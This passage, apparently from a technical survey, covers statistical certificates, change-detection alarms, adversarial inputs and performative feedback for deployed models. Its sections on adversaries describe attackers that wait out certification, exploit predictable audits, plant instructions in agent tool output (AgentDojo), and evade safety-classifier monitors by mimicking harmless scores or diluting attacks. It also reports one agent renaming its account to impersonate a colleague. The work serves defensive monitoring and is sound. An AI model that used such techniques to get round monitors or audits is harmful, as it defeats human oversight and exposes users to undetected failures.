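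Their practical rule stakes nothing while the observed failure rate is below the limit, which avoids the losses but reacts late. In the example, the failure rate since launch doesn't pass 0.3% until about 2,140 requests after the change. If the rule sets the stake using only the latest 1,000 requests, this wait falls to about 300 requests. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because the stake still depends only on the past. But the guarantee is for a single test, so it doesn't cover dropping old factors from the wealth itself, which amounts to starting a new test at every step.

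Another remedy is to divide the initial wealth among many bettors who start at different times. With the k(k + 1) rule and a new bettor every 1,000 requests, the alarm in the example comes after about 1,330 requests. With a new bettor at every request, it comes after about 3,960. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) divides the wealth more evenly, so that not knowing the change time t0 reduces log-wealth by about ln t0 nats instead of 2 ln t0. The paper also proves that no method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm can avoid a delay of order ln t0 for all change times.

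Their monitor compares scores of incoming data with a fixed reference set and needs no labels. In their tests, the median detection delay of an earlier method of this kind grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal samples. The new monitor's delay hardly depended on when the shift came, and after 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples the monitor detected shifts two to five times faster than existing methods.

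### Experiments with risk alarms

In one simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the share of one class started at 25% and rose by 10 percentage points after every 200 requests until it reached 85%. The classifier was trained on data with a 25% share, and the two classes overlapped, so its error rate rose too. Of the tests they compared, only the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein test was valid under this drift, and it consistently raised an alarm.

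They also tested image classifiers on corrupted pictures. For handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points, only shifting the digit's position was consistently harmful, though to a person it is arguably the mildest corruption. In a second test, the model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph and failed if the set missed the true label. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the densest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. In both tests, a person looking at the pictures could easily have misjudged which corruptions mattered, which is a good reason to monitor the loss itself.

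Timans and colleagues monitored about 100 decision thresholds at once, with a limit of 10% and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10% for each. In the first test, a classifier had to flag outliers, whose share rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. The second test used satellite images from successive years, and the third used sensor data from a ship's gas turbine as it wore out. The table gives the average delay in steps, with one observation per step. The first method in the table raises an alarm as soon as the observed average passes the limit, with no statistical margin.

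| Data | History used | Observed average | Betting | Empirical-Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | all | 408 | 563 | 807 |
| Outliers | last 50 steps | 77 | 349 | 833 |
| Satellite images | all | 166 | 262 | 324 |
| Satellite images | last 50 steps | 101 | 239 | 334 |
| Ship turbine | all | 1,373 | 1,416 | 3,527 |
| Ship turbine | last 50 steps | 146 | 394 | 1,077 |

The observed average raised alarms fastest, but with a 50-step window it exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate for 71% of the thresholds in the outlier test. The two methods with guarantees raised no false alarms in 50 trials. Betting was always the faster of these two, and on the turbine data the short window cut betting's delay by almost three quarters. The paper associates the observed average with Podkopaev and Ramdas, but their test includes a confidence margin, so the observed average's false alarms are not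 evidence against it.

In a variant of the first test, all the data became outliers early on, and betting raised an alarm 91 steps later. This delay is a poor measure of betting's speed, because the experiment allowed no alarms during the first 100 steps.

### Accepting an occasional false alarm

An alarm with a 5% chance of ever being false takes longer to detect a change the longer the service has run without one. Many change detectors instead allow occasional false alarms and limit how often they occur. They guarantee a minimum average run length, which is the mean time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed.

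A classical construction by Gary Lorden starts a new test at every request and raises an alarm when any of them rejects. If each test has a false-alarm probability of delta, the average run length is at least 1/delta requests. For an average run length of 100,000, each test needs a delta of 1/100,000, which means it needs 11.5 nats of evidence to reject. If the limit is 0.5% and the risk jumps from 0.1% to 2%, the lower bound above with eta = 1 gives an alarm about 1,010 requests after the jump, however long the service has been running.

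An operator can start a new lower bound every 1,000 requests and split a 5% false-alarm budget among them by the k(k + 1) rule. If the jump comes after 100,000 requests, the alarm comes after about 1,070 more requests and 21 failures. This is nearly as fast as Lorden's construction, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5%. The certificate computed since launch would have taken 17,900 requests to pass 0.5%. Restarted lower bounds remain valid under any drift, and an alarm identifies a stretch of requests whose average risk was above the limit. For most operators, this is probably the best alarm to run alongside a certificate.

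An average run length is hard to interpret without its unit. A service with a million requests a week could raise ten false alarms a week and still have an average run length of 100,000 requests. In the mortgage study, Xu checks once a month, so at a level of 5% the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. The check monitors how strongly the model's scores relate to prepayment. For a model frozen in 2015, it signalled a decline in April 2018, 28 months into the test period.

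### Backward confidence sequences

Some operators have no fixed limit and only want to know whether the failure rate has changed. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) compares two sets of intervals for the mean. One set is computed forward from launch and the other backward from the latest observation, so the first backward intervals use only the newest data. If the mean has never changed, both sets should contain it, and the detector raises an alarm when they no longer overlap.

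With an error level of alpha for each sequence, the average run length is at least 1/(2 alpha) − 3/2, or about 500 observations for alpha = 0.1%. If a detector uses only the forward sequence, its delay grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change. Adding the backward sequence removes this growth. In one run, the mean of unit-variance normal data rose from 0 to 0.4 after 800 observations, and the detector detected the change 464 observations later. To look only for harmful changes, an operator can compare an upper bound from the forward sequence with a lower bound from the backward one.

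Reversing time usually requires independent data, because a forward martingale need not be a martingale in reverse. A follow-up, *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023), avoids the problem by starting a new forward confidence sequence at every observation and raising an alarm when no value lies in all the intervals. This raises the guaranteed average run length to 1/alpha and keeps the bound on the delay. But both detectors assume that the mean is constant until the change. A failure rate that drifts slowly from 0.1% to 0.15% would eventually trigger them, even if the operator's limit is 0.5%.

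### Alarms for any change in the data

Conformal test martingales test for changes in the whole distribution of the data. The monitor scores how unusual each request is, for example by the size of the model's error, and ranks the score among earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, the ranks are independent and evenly spread, so no strategy for betting on them can be expected to profit. A large gain in a bettor's wealth is therefore evidence that the distribution has changed, though the change may be harmless.

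*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case with medical expenditure data. The model's prediction intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the mix of people in the data changed, the intervals contained it more often than before, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm.

*WATCH* reduces such alarms by weighting the earlier scores with estimated density ratios, much as old failures are reweighted under covariate shift. It tests the hypothesis that only the mix of inputs has changed and that the estimated ratios are correct. On the same data, the weighted martingale adapted to the shift and raised no alarm. On photographs with slight changes in brightness, only the standard martingale raised an alarm, but with severe changes both did. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. If the weighted martingale raises an alarm and this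 one doesn't, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues measured how quickly the methods detect a harmful change in that relation. The table gives the average delay, in observations, over 200 runs. Each method has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm in the first two columns of results, and an average run length of 20,000 in the last two.

| Dataset | *WATCH*, 1% | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% | *WATCH*, run length | Podkopaev and Ramdas, run length |
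|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

*WATCH* was three to five times faster under the stricter guarantee, but under the looser one the difference was small on two of the three datasets. An alarm from *WATCH* means that the inputs have changed in a way the weights don't capture, or that outcomes have changed for the same inputs. Either change can occur without raising the failure rate, so an operator who has promised a limit on failures still needs a lower bound on the risk to show that the failure rate exceeded it.

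Dependence between observations can also invalidate a monitor's guarantees. The first four versions of *WATCH* omitted a necessary condition from its main theorem: each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The corrected version gives a counterexample with three observations to show why the condition is needed. Covariate shift, the method's main use, satisfies it. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes a related difficulty with forecasting models that adapt during use. Their successive errors can depend on one another, which can make the monitor's scores dependent too. The scores are then not exchangeable even without a shift, so the usual limit on false alarms no longer applies.

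## Inputs chosen by an adversary

A running certificate stays valid even if an attacker reads every earlier reply before writing the next request. The proof uses only the expected loss on each request given the earlier record, so it doesn't matter who wrote the request or why. However, the certificate then covers only the requests the attacker chose to send.

### The order of play

For each request, events have to happen in this order:

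1. The operator fixes the model, the definition of failure and the tuning number eta.
2. The attacker chooses the input, possibly knowing all earlier requests, replies and outcomes.
3. The model draws any random numbers it uses and replies.
4. The operator scores the reply, which gives the loss.

The attacker's knowledge doesn't invalidate the proof, because all of it can be included in the record before request i. Given that record, the next input may be fixed or random, but either way the loss has some expected value mu_i, so each factor of the Catoni-type supermartingale still has expectation at most 1. The attacker can raise mu_i as far as the model's weaknesses allow, but can't make the observed losses fall systematically below mu_i.

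When an operator audits requests at random, the attacker must not be able to predict which ones will be audited. Suppose the operator audits 10% of requests using a predictable random-number generator, and the attacker sends a harmful request whenever there will be no audit. After 10,000 requests the audits have found no failures, so the bound with eta = 0.5 is 0.76%, but the running risk could be 90%. The operator can prevent this by choosing whether to audit each request after the reply, using randomness that no outsider can predict.

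### The same bound for different records

Chugg and colleagues define the record before a request as the earlier data alone. The proof also works for a larger record, provided each loss enters the record before the next request begins (in probability terms, the losses are adapted to the filtration). The published number stays the same because its formula uses only the failure count, the number of requests, the KL divergence, eta and delta. But a larger record changes the conditional risks, and therefore the running risk that the number bounds.

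Suppose 1.2% of requests are hard and the model fails on 20% of those, depending on its random seed. It never fails on the rest. In a log of 10,000 requests, 110 happen to be hard and the model fails on 20 of them.

| Record before each request | Conditional risk | Running risk |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier requests and outcomes | always 0.24% | 0.24% |
| The same, plus the current input | 20% if hard, otherwise 0 | 0.22% |
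| The same, plus the current random seed | 1 for a failure, otherwise 0 | 0.20% |

The usual bound of 0.33% holds for each row separately at 95% confidence. In the last row, the running risk is the observed failure rate, which the operator already knows.

A deterministic model has no seed, so the last two rows are identical. If the attacker also follows a fixed script, the earlier record determines the next loss, as with the replayed test set, and all three rows are identical. The supermartingale then stays at its starting value. Its factor is 1 after a success and exp(−eta)/(1 − c) after a failure, which is also 1 because c = 1 − exp(−eta). It can't reach 20, so the certificate is certain to be true but uninformative.

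An operator who wants an informative certificate should state what the certificate treats as random. This can be the mix of requests from ordinary users. The probability that an attacker sends a particular input is mathematically defined, but the operator has no way to learn it.

### Failures that an average can hide

A long good record delays the response to an attack, just as it does for the sudden faults discussed earlier, but an attacker can also build that record by behaving normally at first. If the operator intervenes when the certificate passes 0.5%, every 253 extra harmless requests allow about one more failure before the operator intervenes. The lower bound from the previous section, which restarts every 1,000 requests, is much harder to dilute with harmless requests. After 100,000 requests, it would raise an alarm within 13 to 21 consecutive failures.

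If inspection stops once the operator issues a certificate, the attacker can do far more damage. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, studies certificates that nobody can revoke. The attacker stays inactive during the assessment, so the records have exactly the distribution they would have without an attacker. The assessor therefore certifies the attacked system as often as an honest one. Suppose an honest system gets its certificate with probability at least 1 − gamma, and H uninspected requests follow. If the failure probability is v under attack and p otherwise, the expected number of extra failures is at least

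H (v − p)(1 − gamma).

With H = 1,000, v = 50%, p = 0 and gamma = 5%, that is 475 extra failures. A longer or stricter test doesn't reduce this number if honest systems still pass just as often. The certificate remains true of the assessment period. This result is a version of the earlier argument that no log can bound the next request's risk.

Singh also tried such attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which language-model agents use tools and attackers plant instructions in the tools' output. Singh continued each of 48 certified histories twice, once with an active attacker and once without. There were 96 security violations in 192 tasks with the attacker active, and none in 191 without. In another experiment, a language model controlled the attack but wasn't told when certification happened. It received only a noisy signal that indicated the right phase 80% of the time. It caused 2.07 violations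 per run, compared with 1.41 when the signal was random. This result is weaker, because counting undefined outcomes in the least favourable way cuts the difference from 0.67 to 0.28, with an interval that includes zero. Still, keeping the certification date secret looks like poor protection.

A second danger is that the same failure can occur in many copies of a model at once. Suppose an operator sends each new instruction to 1,000 identical copies, and each instruction has a 1% chance of making them all fail. The first ten cause no failures. If we add the 10,000 outcomes to the record one by one, the first copy has a conditional risk of 1% on each instruction, and once it succeeds, the other 999 have a risk of zero. The running risk is therefore 0.001%, well below the bound of 0.03% for a clean log of this length.

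But before the next instruction goes out, each copy has a 1% chance of failing, and we should expect 10 failures. To certify this risk, the operator has to treat each batch as one observation whose loss is the share of copies that fail. Ten clean batches then give a bound of 26%. The 0.03% bound doesn't apply here because the losses within a batch are not yet in the record when the batch starts, so they are not adapted to that record.

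Attackers may also be a small share of users. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 requests are attacks, of which 10 succeed, and 10 ordinary requests fail as well. The risk per request has the usual upper bound of 0.33%. Since attacks are 0.5% of requests, their average risk could still be as high as 0.33%/0.5%, or 66%. The bound per request is similarly loose for any small group of users. Applying the same formula to the 50 attacks alone gives an upper bound of 38% on the risk per attack, compared with an observed rate of 20%.

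A separate certificate for attacks requires the operator to identify attacks before seeing whether they succeed. If the operator notices only the successful ones, the model will have failed on every known attack. If the operator publishes both certificates, the two must also share the error budget.

A loss of 0 or 1 gives a wrong refund of £5 the same weight as a leak of the customer database. The operator could instead score each failure by its cost, divided by the largest possible cost. But if that largest cost is £10 million, even after 10,000 requests without a failure the operator can only conclude that the average expected cost is at most about £3,000 per request. Separate certificates for minor and severe failures are easier to interpret, although the bound on severe failures may still be too high to be useful.

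### Worst-case and regret guarantees

A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has sent yet. For example, a proof might show that a payment tool never transfers more than £100, whatever the user types. One counterexample refutes such a guarantee, whereas a running certificate can remain valid after many failures. A log of past requests can't establish a worst-case guarantee, because the attacker may know an input that isn't in the log.

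A stopping rule can still limit the number of failures in the worst case. Singh analyses a monitor that shuts the system down permanently when a betting test rejects a reference failure rate. The test averages its bets over many possible higher rates. With a reference rate of 0.3%, a false-alarm probability of 5% and a horizon of 10,000 requests, this rule never allows more than 57 failures, whatever the attacker does. The guarantee requires that the operator see every failure immediately and that stopping prevent further harm. The attacker can also use the rule to shut down the service by provoking enough failures.

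In AgentDojo tests, this monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks against an attacker who knew the rule and could see the monitor's current value. Part of the reduction came from a drop in the average number of completed tasks, from 24 to about 12, but violations per executed task also fell, from 50% to about 31%.

Online learning also allows an adversary to choose the inputs, but its guarantees usually bound regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of a reference model on the same inputs. Orabona (2019) introduces regret in *Online Learning* with a guessing game. In each round, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the loss is the squared error. If the player always guesses the average of the earlier numbers, the regret against the best single guess in hindsight is at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds. For 10,000 rounds,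 this bound is about 0.004 per round.

But if the adversary alternates between 0 and 1, the best single guess is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 per round, and the player loses about as much despite the tiny regret. Similarly, if every available prompt template fails on 30% of attacks, a method that chooses among them can have zero regret and still fail on 30%. To limit the failure rate itself, the operator would also need a limit on the reference model's failures.

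Regret can still help to prove a certificate. Lugosi and Neu (2023), in *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, imagine a game in which a model's cost on each data point is its loss minus its expected loss. The data are independent, and the player must choose a distribution over models before seeing each point, so any player's expected total cost is zero. For a trained model, let the gap be its risk minus its average training loss. Always playing this model costs minus the gap per round, which leads to the identity

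gap = regret / n − the player's average cost.

The last term is a martingale average and is probably close to zero. So if some player has low regret against the trained model, the gap must be small, and nobody has to run that player's algorithm. A standard algorithm that weights models by their past performance yields one of the original PAC-Bayes bounds. Lugosi and Neu also point out that a bound on this gap gives a confidence interval for the risk, unlike a bound on the excess over the best model's risk.

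### Monitoring safety classifiers under attack

Many operators use a safety classifier, a model that flags harmful requests or replies, as a filter or an automated judge. Its accuracy on known attacks can be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports tests of publicly available classifiers on prompts from public datasets and on 145 newly written prompts. The best classifier overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. The comparison is rough because the public set contained many more harmless prompts and the new set reflected one researcher's idea of a hard attack. But the 57-point drop is too large to be due to the small sample.

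In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Attacks made up about 17% of their dataset, so at the higher rate, missed attacks were about 0.9% of all requests. If only one request in a thousand were an attack, they would be 0.0055% of requests, and a certificate that bounds missed attacks as a share of all requests would hardly reflect the decline. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the detector, so a determined attacker could probably evade it more often.

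Because labels arrive slowly, an operator may monitor the classifier's scores instead. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample and raised an alarm when the two differed too much. The test was fairly easy, because the streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor detected the switch after it began and raised no alarm on a matching stream without one. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 requests.

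The result was very different for 22 attacks that had fooled DeBERTa, one of the four classifiers. A monitor of DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Successful attacks get scores close to those of harmless requests, so the score distribution barely changes. If DeBERTa were the operator's only judge, the log would also count these attacks as handled correctly, and the certificate would be too low.

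Attackers can also stay below the alarm threshold by mixing attacks into normal traffic. In a simulation, harmful requests had to reach 20% of traffic before the monitor detected them at least 80% of the time. Methods that accumulate small deviations reached the same detection rate when harmful requests were 4% of traffic, but took about 930 requests. Lowering the alarm threshold risks more false alarms because ordinary traffic varies too. When Leong replaced uniform test traffic with a mixture that included code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture reduced it to 2.6%.

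Comparing two classifiers works better when an attacker targets only one of them. Comparing DeBERTa with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, exposed 37 of the 49 attacks that DeBERTa had scored as safe. Using a different second classifier exposed 46. But when an attacker could optimise against two related classifiers at once, both scored 11 of 20 prompts as safe after the attack. The attack succeeded on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged.

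In these tests, none of 50 attacks that fooled DeBERTa also fooled Llama Guard. Llama Guard would therefore look almost perfect as a reference model on a log of such attacks, but attackers would change their inputs if the operator switched to it. Neither a regret bound nor a PAC-Bayes comparison on the old log accounts for that change.

Confidence scores can be misleading even without an attacker. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated small changes, like those a model update might cause, in the numerical representations that a safety classifier receives. At the largest change, only 36% of high-confidence predictions were correct. Average confidence could stay at 70% to 75% while balanced accuracy was close to chance, so detecting the problem required labelled data.

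A judge may also fail to return a score. Leong asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to rate prompts under a limit on output length, which included its hidden reasoning. It returned valid scores for about half of the simple harmless prompts at a limit of 46 tokens, but needed 117 tokens to reach the same rate on the attack prompts, which were also longer. At a limit in between, most of the missing scores would come from attacks. If the software treats an empty reply as "safe", these attacks enter the log as successes. As with late labels, the operator should count each missing score as a failure until a person has checked the request.

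## When the model's actions change the data

Ordinary users and the world around a model also respond to its actions. Customers who get a vague answer write again, a doctor who reads a prediction changes the treatment, and a coding agent later works with files it edited. The running certificate stays valid, as it does under attack, but the conditional risks now depend on the model's earlier actions. The certificate therefore covers only the requests that arose in the deployment that took place. A second deployment of the same model, or a deployment of another model, could produce different requests.

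### The same model deployed twice

The Pólya urn, a standard model of self-reinforcing chance, shows how much two deployments can differ. The urn starts with one failure ball and one success ball. For each request, we draw a ball at random to decide the outcome, then put it back with another of the same kind. Each failure makes later failures more likely.

After t requests with S failures, the urn holds t + 2 balls, and S + 1 of them are failure balls, so

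mu_(t+1) = (S + 1) / (t + 2).

Early draws change this number a lot, but after 10,000 requests another draw changes it by at most 0.01 percentage points. The conditional risk and the running risk settle near the same limit.

Suppose the first deployment has 1,000 failures in 10,000 requests. The current risk is then 10.0%, and the running risk is typically about 10.1%. With eta set to 0.1 in advance and delta at 5%, the Catoni-type bound is 10.8%. This is about as good as a certificate can be, and in this case it also describes the risk on the next request.

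To see what a second deployment would do, we need the distribution of S. Any particular sequence with S failures among t requests has probability

S! (t − S)! / (t + 1)!,

whatever the order of the failures. There are t!/(S! (t − S)!) such sequences, and multiplying the two expressions gives 1/(t + 1). Every number of failures from 0 to t is therefore equally likely, and the long-run failure rate is uniform between 0 and 100%. A second deployment starts with a fresh urn, so it has an 89% chance of settling above the first one's certificate of 10.8%. On average, the long-run rates of two deployments differ by 33 percentage points.

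No test on a single log can even detect that there is feedback. Suppose that a failure rate is instead drawn uniformly at random at launch, and every request then fails independently at that rate. Each sequence of outcomes has exactly the same probability as with the urn. The difference still matters to the operator. Suppose people handle the first eight requests without a failure, and these successes enter the urn. It then holds nine success balls and one failure ball, and the expected long-run failure rate drops from 50% to 10%. If the rate was fixed at launch, having people handle those eight requests has no effect on later ones.

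To certify how a new deployment will behave, the operator has to treat each past deployment as one observation, as with the batches of identical copies in the previous section. Even if no deployment had a failure, it takes 29 independent deployments to bring the bound on the next one's expected failure rate below 10%.

### Agents that build on their own mistakes

Similar feedback can affect language models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum as new words came in. They edited the conversation history to control how many of the earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell over a long history when all the earlier answers were correct. Larger models were just as prone to repeat errors, but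 models that reason before answering were not affected by their past mistakes.

An agent's error can also persist in its plans or its surroundings. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

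The study covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and visible symptom was 67% of the run. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. These figures are approximate, because a language model annotated the runs and fewer than half of its records were high-confidence. We also can't estimate how often agents fail, because the sample contains only failed runs.

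Compounding errors of this kind can make a test log misleading. Suppose an agent makes its first mistake with probability 0.1% at each step, and every step after that mistake is also wrong. In tasks of 100 steps, an average of 4.9% of steps are wrong, and 9.5% of tasks contain a mistake. If the operator tested the agent in sessions where a person corrected every mistake immediately, a log of 10,000 steps would contain about 10 failures and give a bound of 0.20%, far below the 4.9% error rate of the agent on its own.

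*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes how errors can compound when a system learns to copy an expert. If the system errs with probability e at each step, its expected loss over H steps can grow like e H², up to a maximum of H. The paper proves that no learning algorithm can avoid this growth without further assumptions.

### Scoring a model that was not in control

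The bound of 0.20% is correct for the situations that arose under supervision. The agent on its own gets into different ones. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a notation for this difference. Let D(theta) be the distribution of data that results from deploying model theta. The performative risk of theta is its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

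PR(theta) = expected loss of theta on data from D(theta).

The decoupled risk separates the deployed model theta from the model theta' that we score:

DPR(theta, theta') = expected loss of theta' on data from D(theta).

The counterfactual gap is PR(theta') − DPR(theta, theta'), the amount by which the risk of theta' would rise if it were in control.

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors at once, so an operator can use one log to score 100 prompt templates. The bound covers the risk that the template serving the requests incurred in deployment, but for the other 99 it covers only their loss on data that the serving template produced.

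Suppose template A is in use and 5% of requests are follow-up questions from customers who didn't understand the first answer. Template B gives shorter answers. It fails on 0.1% of first questions and 2% of follow-ups, so on A's log it fails about 20 times in 10,000. The bound on its failure rate, which accounts for choosing among 100 templates, is 0.45%. But B's short answers leave more customers confused, so once B is in use, 30% of requests are follow-ups and its failure rate is 0.67%.

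The gap can also reverse a comparison between models. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast influences the outcome. A feature X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model with parameter theta forecasts an event with probability 1/2 + theta X. Suppose that deploying the model makes the true probability 1/2 + 0.2X + 0.2 theta X, so forecasts further from 1/2 make the outcome easier to predict. If the model with theta = 0.25 is deployed, its mean squared error is 0.188, and a model with theta = 0.33 has an error of 0.194 on the same data. If the operator deploys the second model instead, its error is 0.183, which is lower than the first model's error when deployed.

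Importance weighting can correct for the difference between the deployed model's actions and the new model's, but only if the operator logged the probability of each action the deployed model took, and the deployed model had some chance of taking every action the new model might take. Even then, one-step weights don't account for long-run effects, such as customers changing what they ask.

### Limits on the gap

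Without such logs, the operator has to assume a limit on how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the response by the Wasserstein (earth mover's) distance, which is the average distance between paired data points when the points of one distribution are matched to those of the other as closely as possible. They assume that this distance between D(theta) and D(theta') is at most epsilon times the distance between the two models. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) notes that epsilon is larger when people can manipulate their data more easily.

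Assume also that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that moving a data point by a distance d changes the loss by at most K d. For each pair of points, the loss of theta' then differs by at most K times their distance. Averaging over the pairs gives

PR(theta') ≤ DPR(theta, theta') + K · epsilon · ‖theta' − theta‖.

With K = 0.5, epsilon = 0.2 and models 0.1 apart, the gap is at most one percentage point. The inequality holds for every theta', so it also holds on average over a posterior. If all logged requests came from D(theta), the operator can increase the certificate by K · epsilon times the average distance between the posterior's models and the deployed model. The sum bounds the expected risk of a single model drawn from the posterior and deployed permanently.

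A loss of 0 or 1 is usually not Lipschitz, because changing a single word in a request can turn a success into a failure. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) avoids this problem by bounding the total variation distance instead. In its lending example, a bank grants loans to applicants whose score exceeds a threshold, and receiving a loan changes an applicant's probability of default. Moving the threshold affects only applicants with scores between its old and new positions. If a loan changes the default probability by 20 percentage points and the move affects 10% of applicants, the total variation distance is at most 2 percentage points, and so is the gap for any loss between 0 and 1.

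For the two templates, the total variation distance is at least 25 points, so this bound is useless. The operator can tighten it by using a limit on how much the failure rate varies between kinds of request. B's failure rate ranges from 0.1% to 2%, so if only the mix of requests changes, the gap is at most 25% of that 1.9-point range, or 0.48 points, which is also the actual gap.

*Performative Risk Control*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), limits how fast the distribution of the loss itself can change. For failures scored 0 or 1, this limits how fast the failure rate can change. The method starts with a decision threshold so cautious that no failure is possible, then lowers it in steps. Before each step, it adds the candidate threshold's observed loss on current data, a statistical margin, and a "performativity guard" of tau times the size of the step. With an observed loss of 2.5%, a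 margin of 1 point, tau at 0.2 and a step of 0.05, the sum is 4.5%, so the step is allowed under a limit of 5%. The next decision uses fresh data collected under the new threshold.

The guarantee requires tau to exceed the true sensitivity, which is usually unknown, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the field. We can't estimate sensitivity from the log of a single deployed model, because that requires comparing the data from two deployments.

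Strong feedback also makes it harder to give guarantees that hold after repeated retraining has reached a stable point. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct two worlds that produce almost the same data at any single deployment. In one, an event happens slightly more often than the model predicts, so retraining drives its probability towards 1, and in the other it happens slightly less often, so retraining drives its probability towards 0. They use these worlds to prove that once the sensitivity L, in their chosen units, reaches 1, no method can guarantee coverage at the stable point without sometimes giving a useless answer. When L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows like 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 times the usual amount at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9.

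All these limits assume that D(theta) exists. Perdomo and colleagues explicitly require that deploying the same model at two different times lead to the same distribution. The urn violates this requirement. When one model is deployed twice, the distance between the models is zero, so the inequality allows no gap, yet the two deployments' long-run failure rates differ by 33 points on average.

### A prediction that changes the treatment

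In medicine, feedback can improve a model's measured accuracy while patients do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer patients, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. It then reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

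A hypothetical example shows the effect on a certificate. Half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The model predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours will survive six months and that those with fast-growing tumours will not.

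| | Everyone treated | Only the slow group treated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecasts | 40% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Deaths within six months | 50% | 60% |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. Both measures of accuracy improve because more patients die as predicted. The hospital's certificate would fall by about ten points if it defined a failure as a wrong forecast, but would rise if it counted deaths. Even then, the certificate couldn't show that the model caused the extra deaths.

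van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration, which means that among patients given a 40% chance, 40% survive. Under their assumptions, which include a previous policy of treating everyone or no one, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. A useful model therefore loses calibration, but so does the harmful one in the example, whose fast group has a predicted survival of 40% and an actual one of 20%. Timans and colleagues cite this work as a reason for continuous monitoring, since a shift in the data may mean that a model is working.

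The opposite error occurs when doctors act on a warning and prevent the predicted event. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of those 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The treatment prevents deterioration in 20 of them, so only 30 alerts are followed by deterioration. As a result, the share of correct alerts appears to fall from 50% to 30%, and a certificate on false alarms would get worse.

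Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) correct for this in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* using an estimate of the model's causal effect on outcomes. In the example, the model lowers the overall rate of deterioration by 2 percentage points, and 10% of patients have alerts. Dividing 2 points by 10% gives a 20-point reduction among patients with alerts, and adding this to the observed 30% restores the original 50%.

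In the simulations, the model's accuracy stayed constant while the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points. The observed share of alerts that were correct differed from its true value by about 65%, and the observed share of events that the model caught differed by about 40%. The corrected estimates stayed close to the truth. However, the correction assumes that the model affects treatment only through its alerts and that the data record everything that influences both treatment and outcome. Nobody can test the second assumption from the data, so a certificate built on the correction would no longer be free of assumptions.

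Withholding the model's output from randomly chosen patients would avoid these assumptions, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes ethically difficult once the model is part of standard care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which only some caregivers get the model. The difference in average patient outcomes between the two groups then shows whether using the model helps.

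### Testing for feedback

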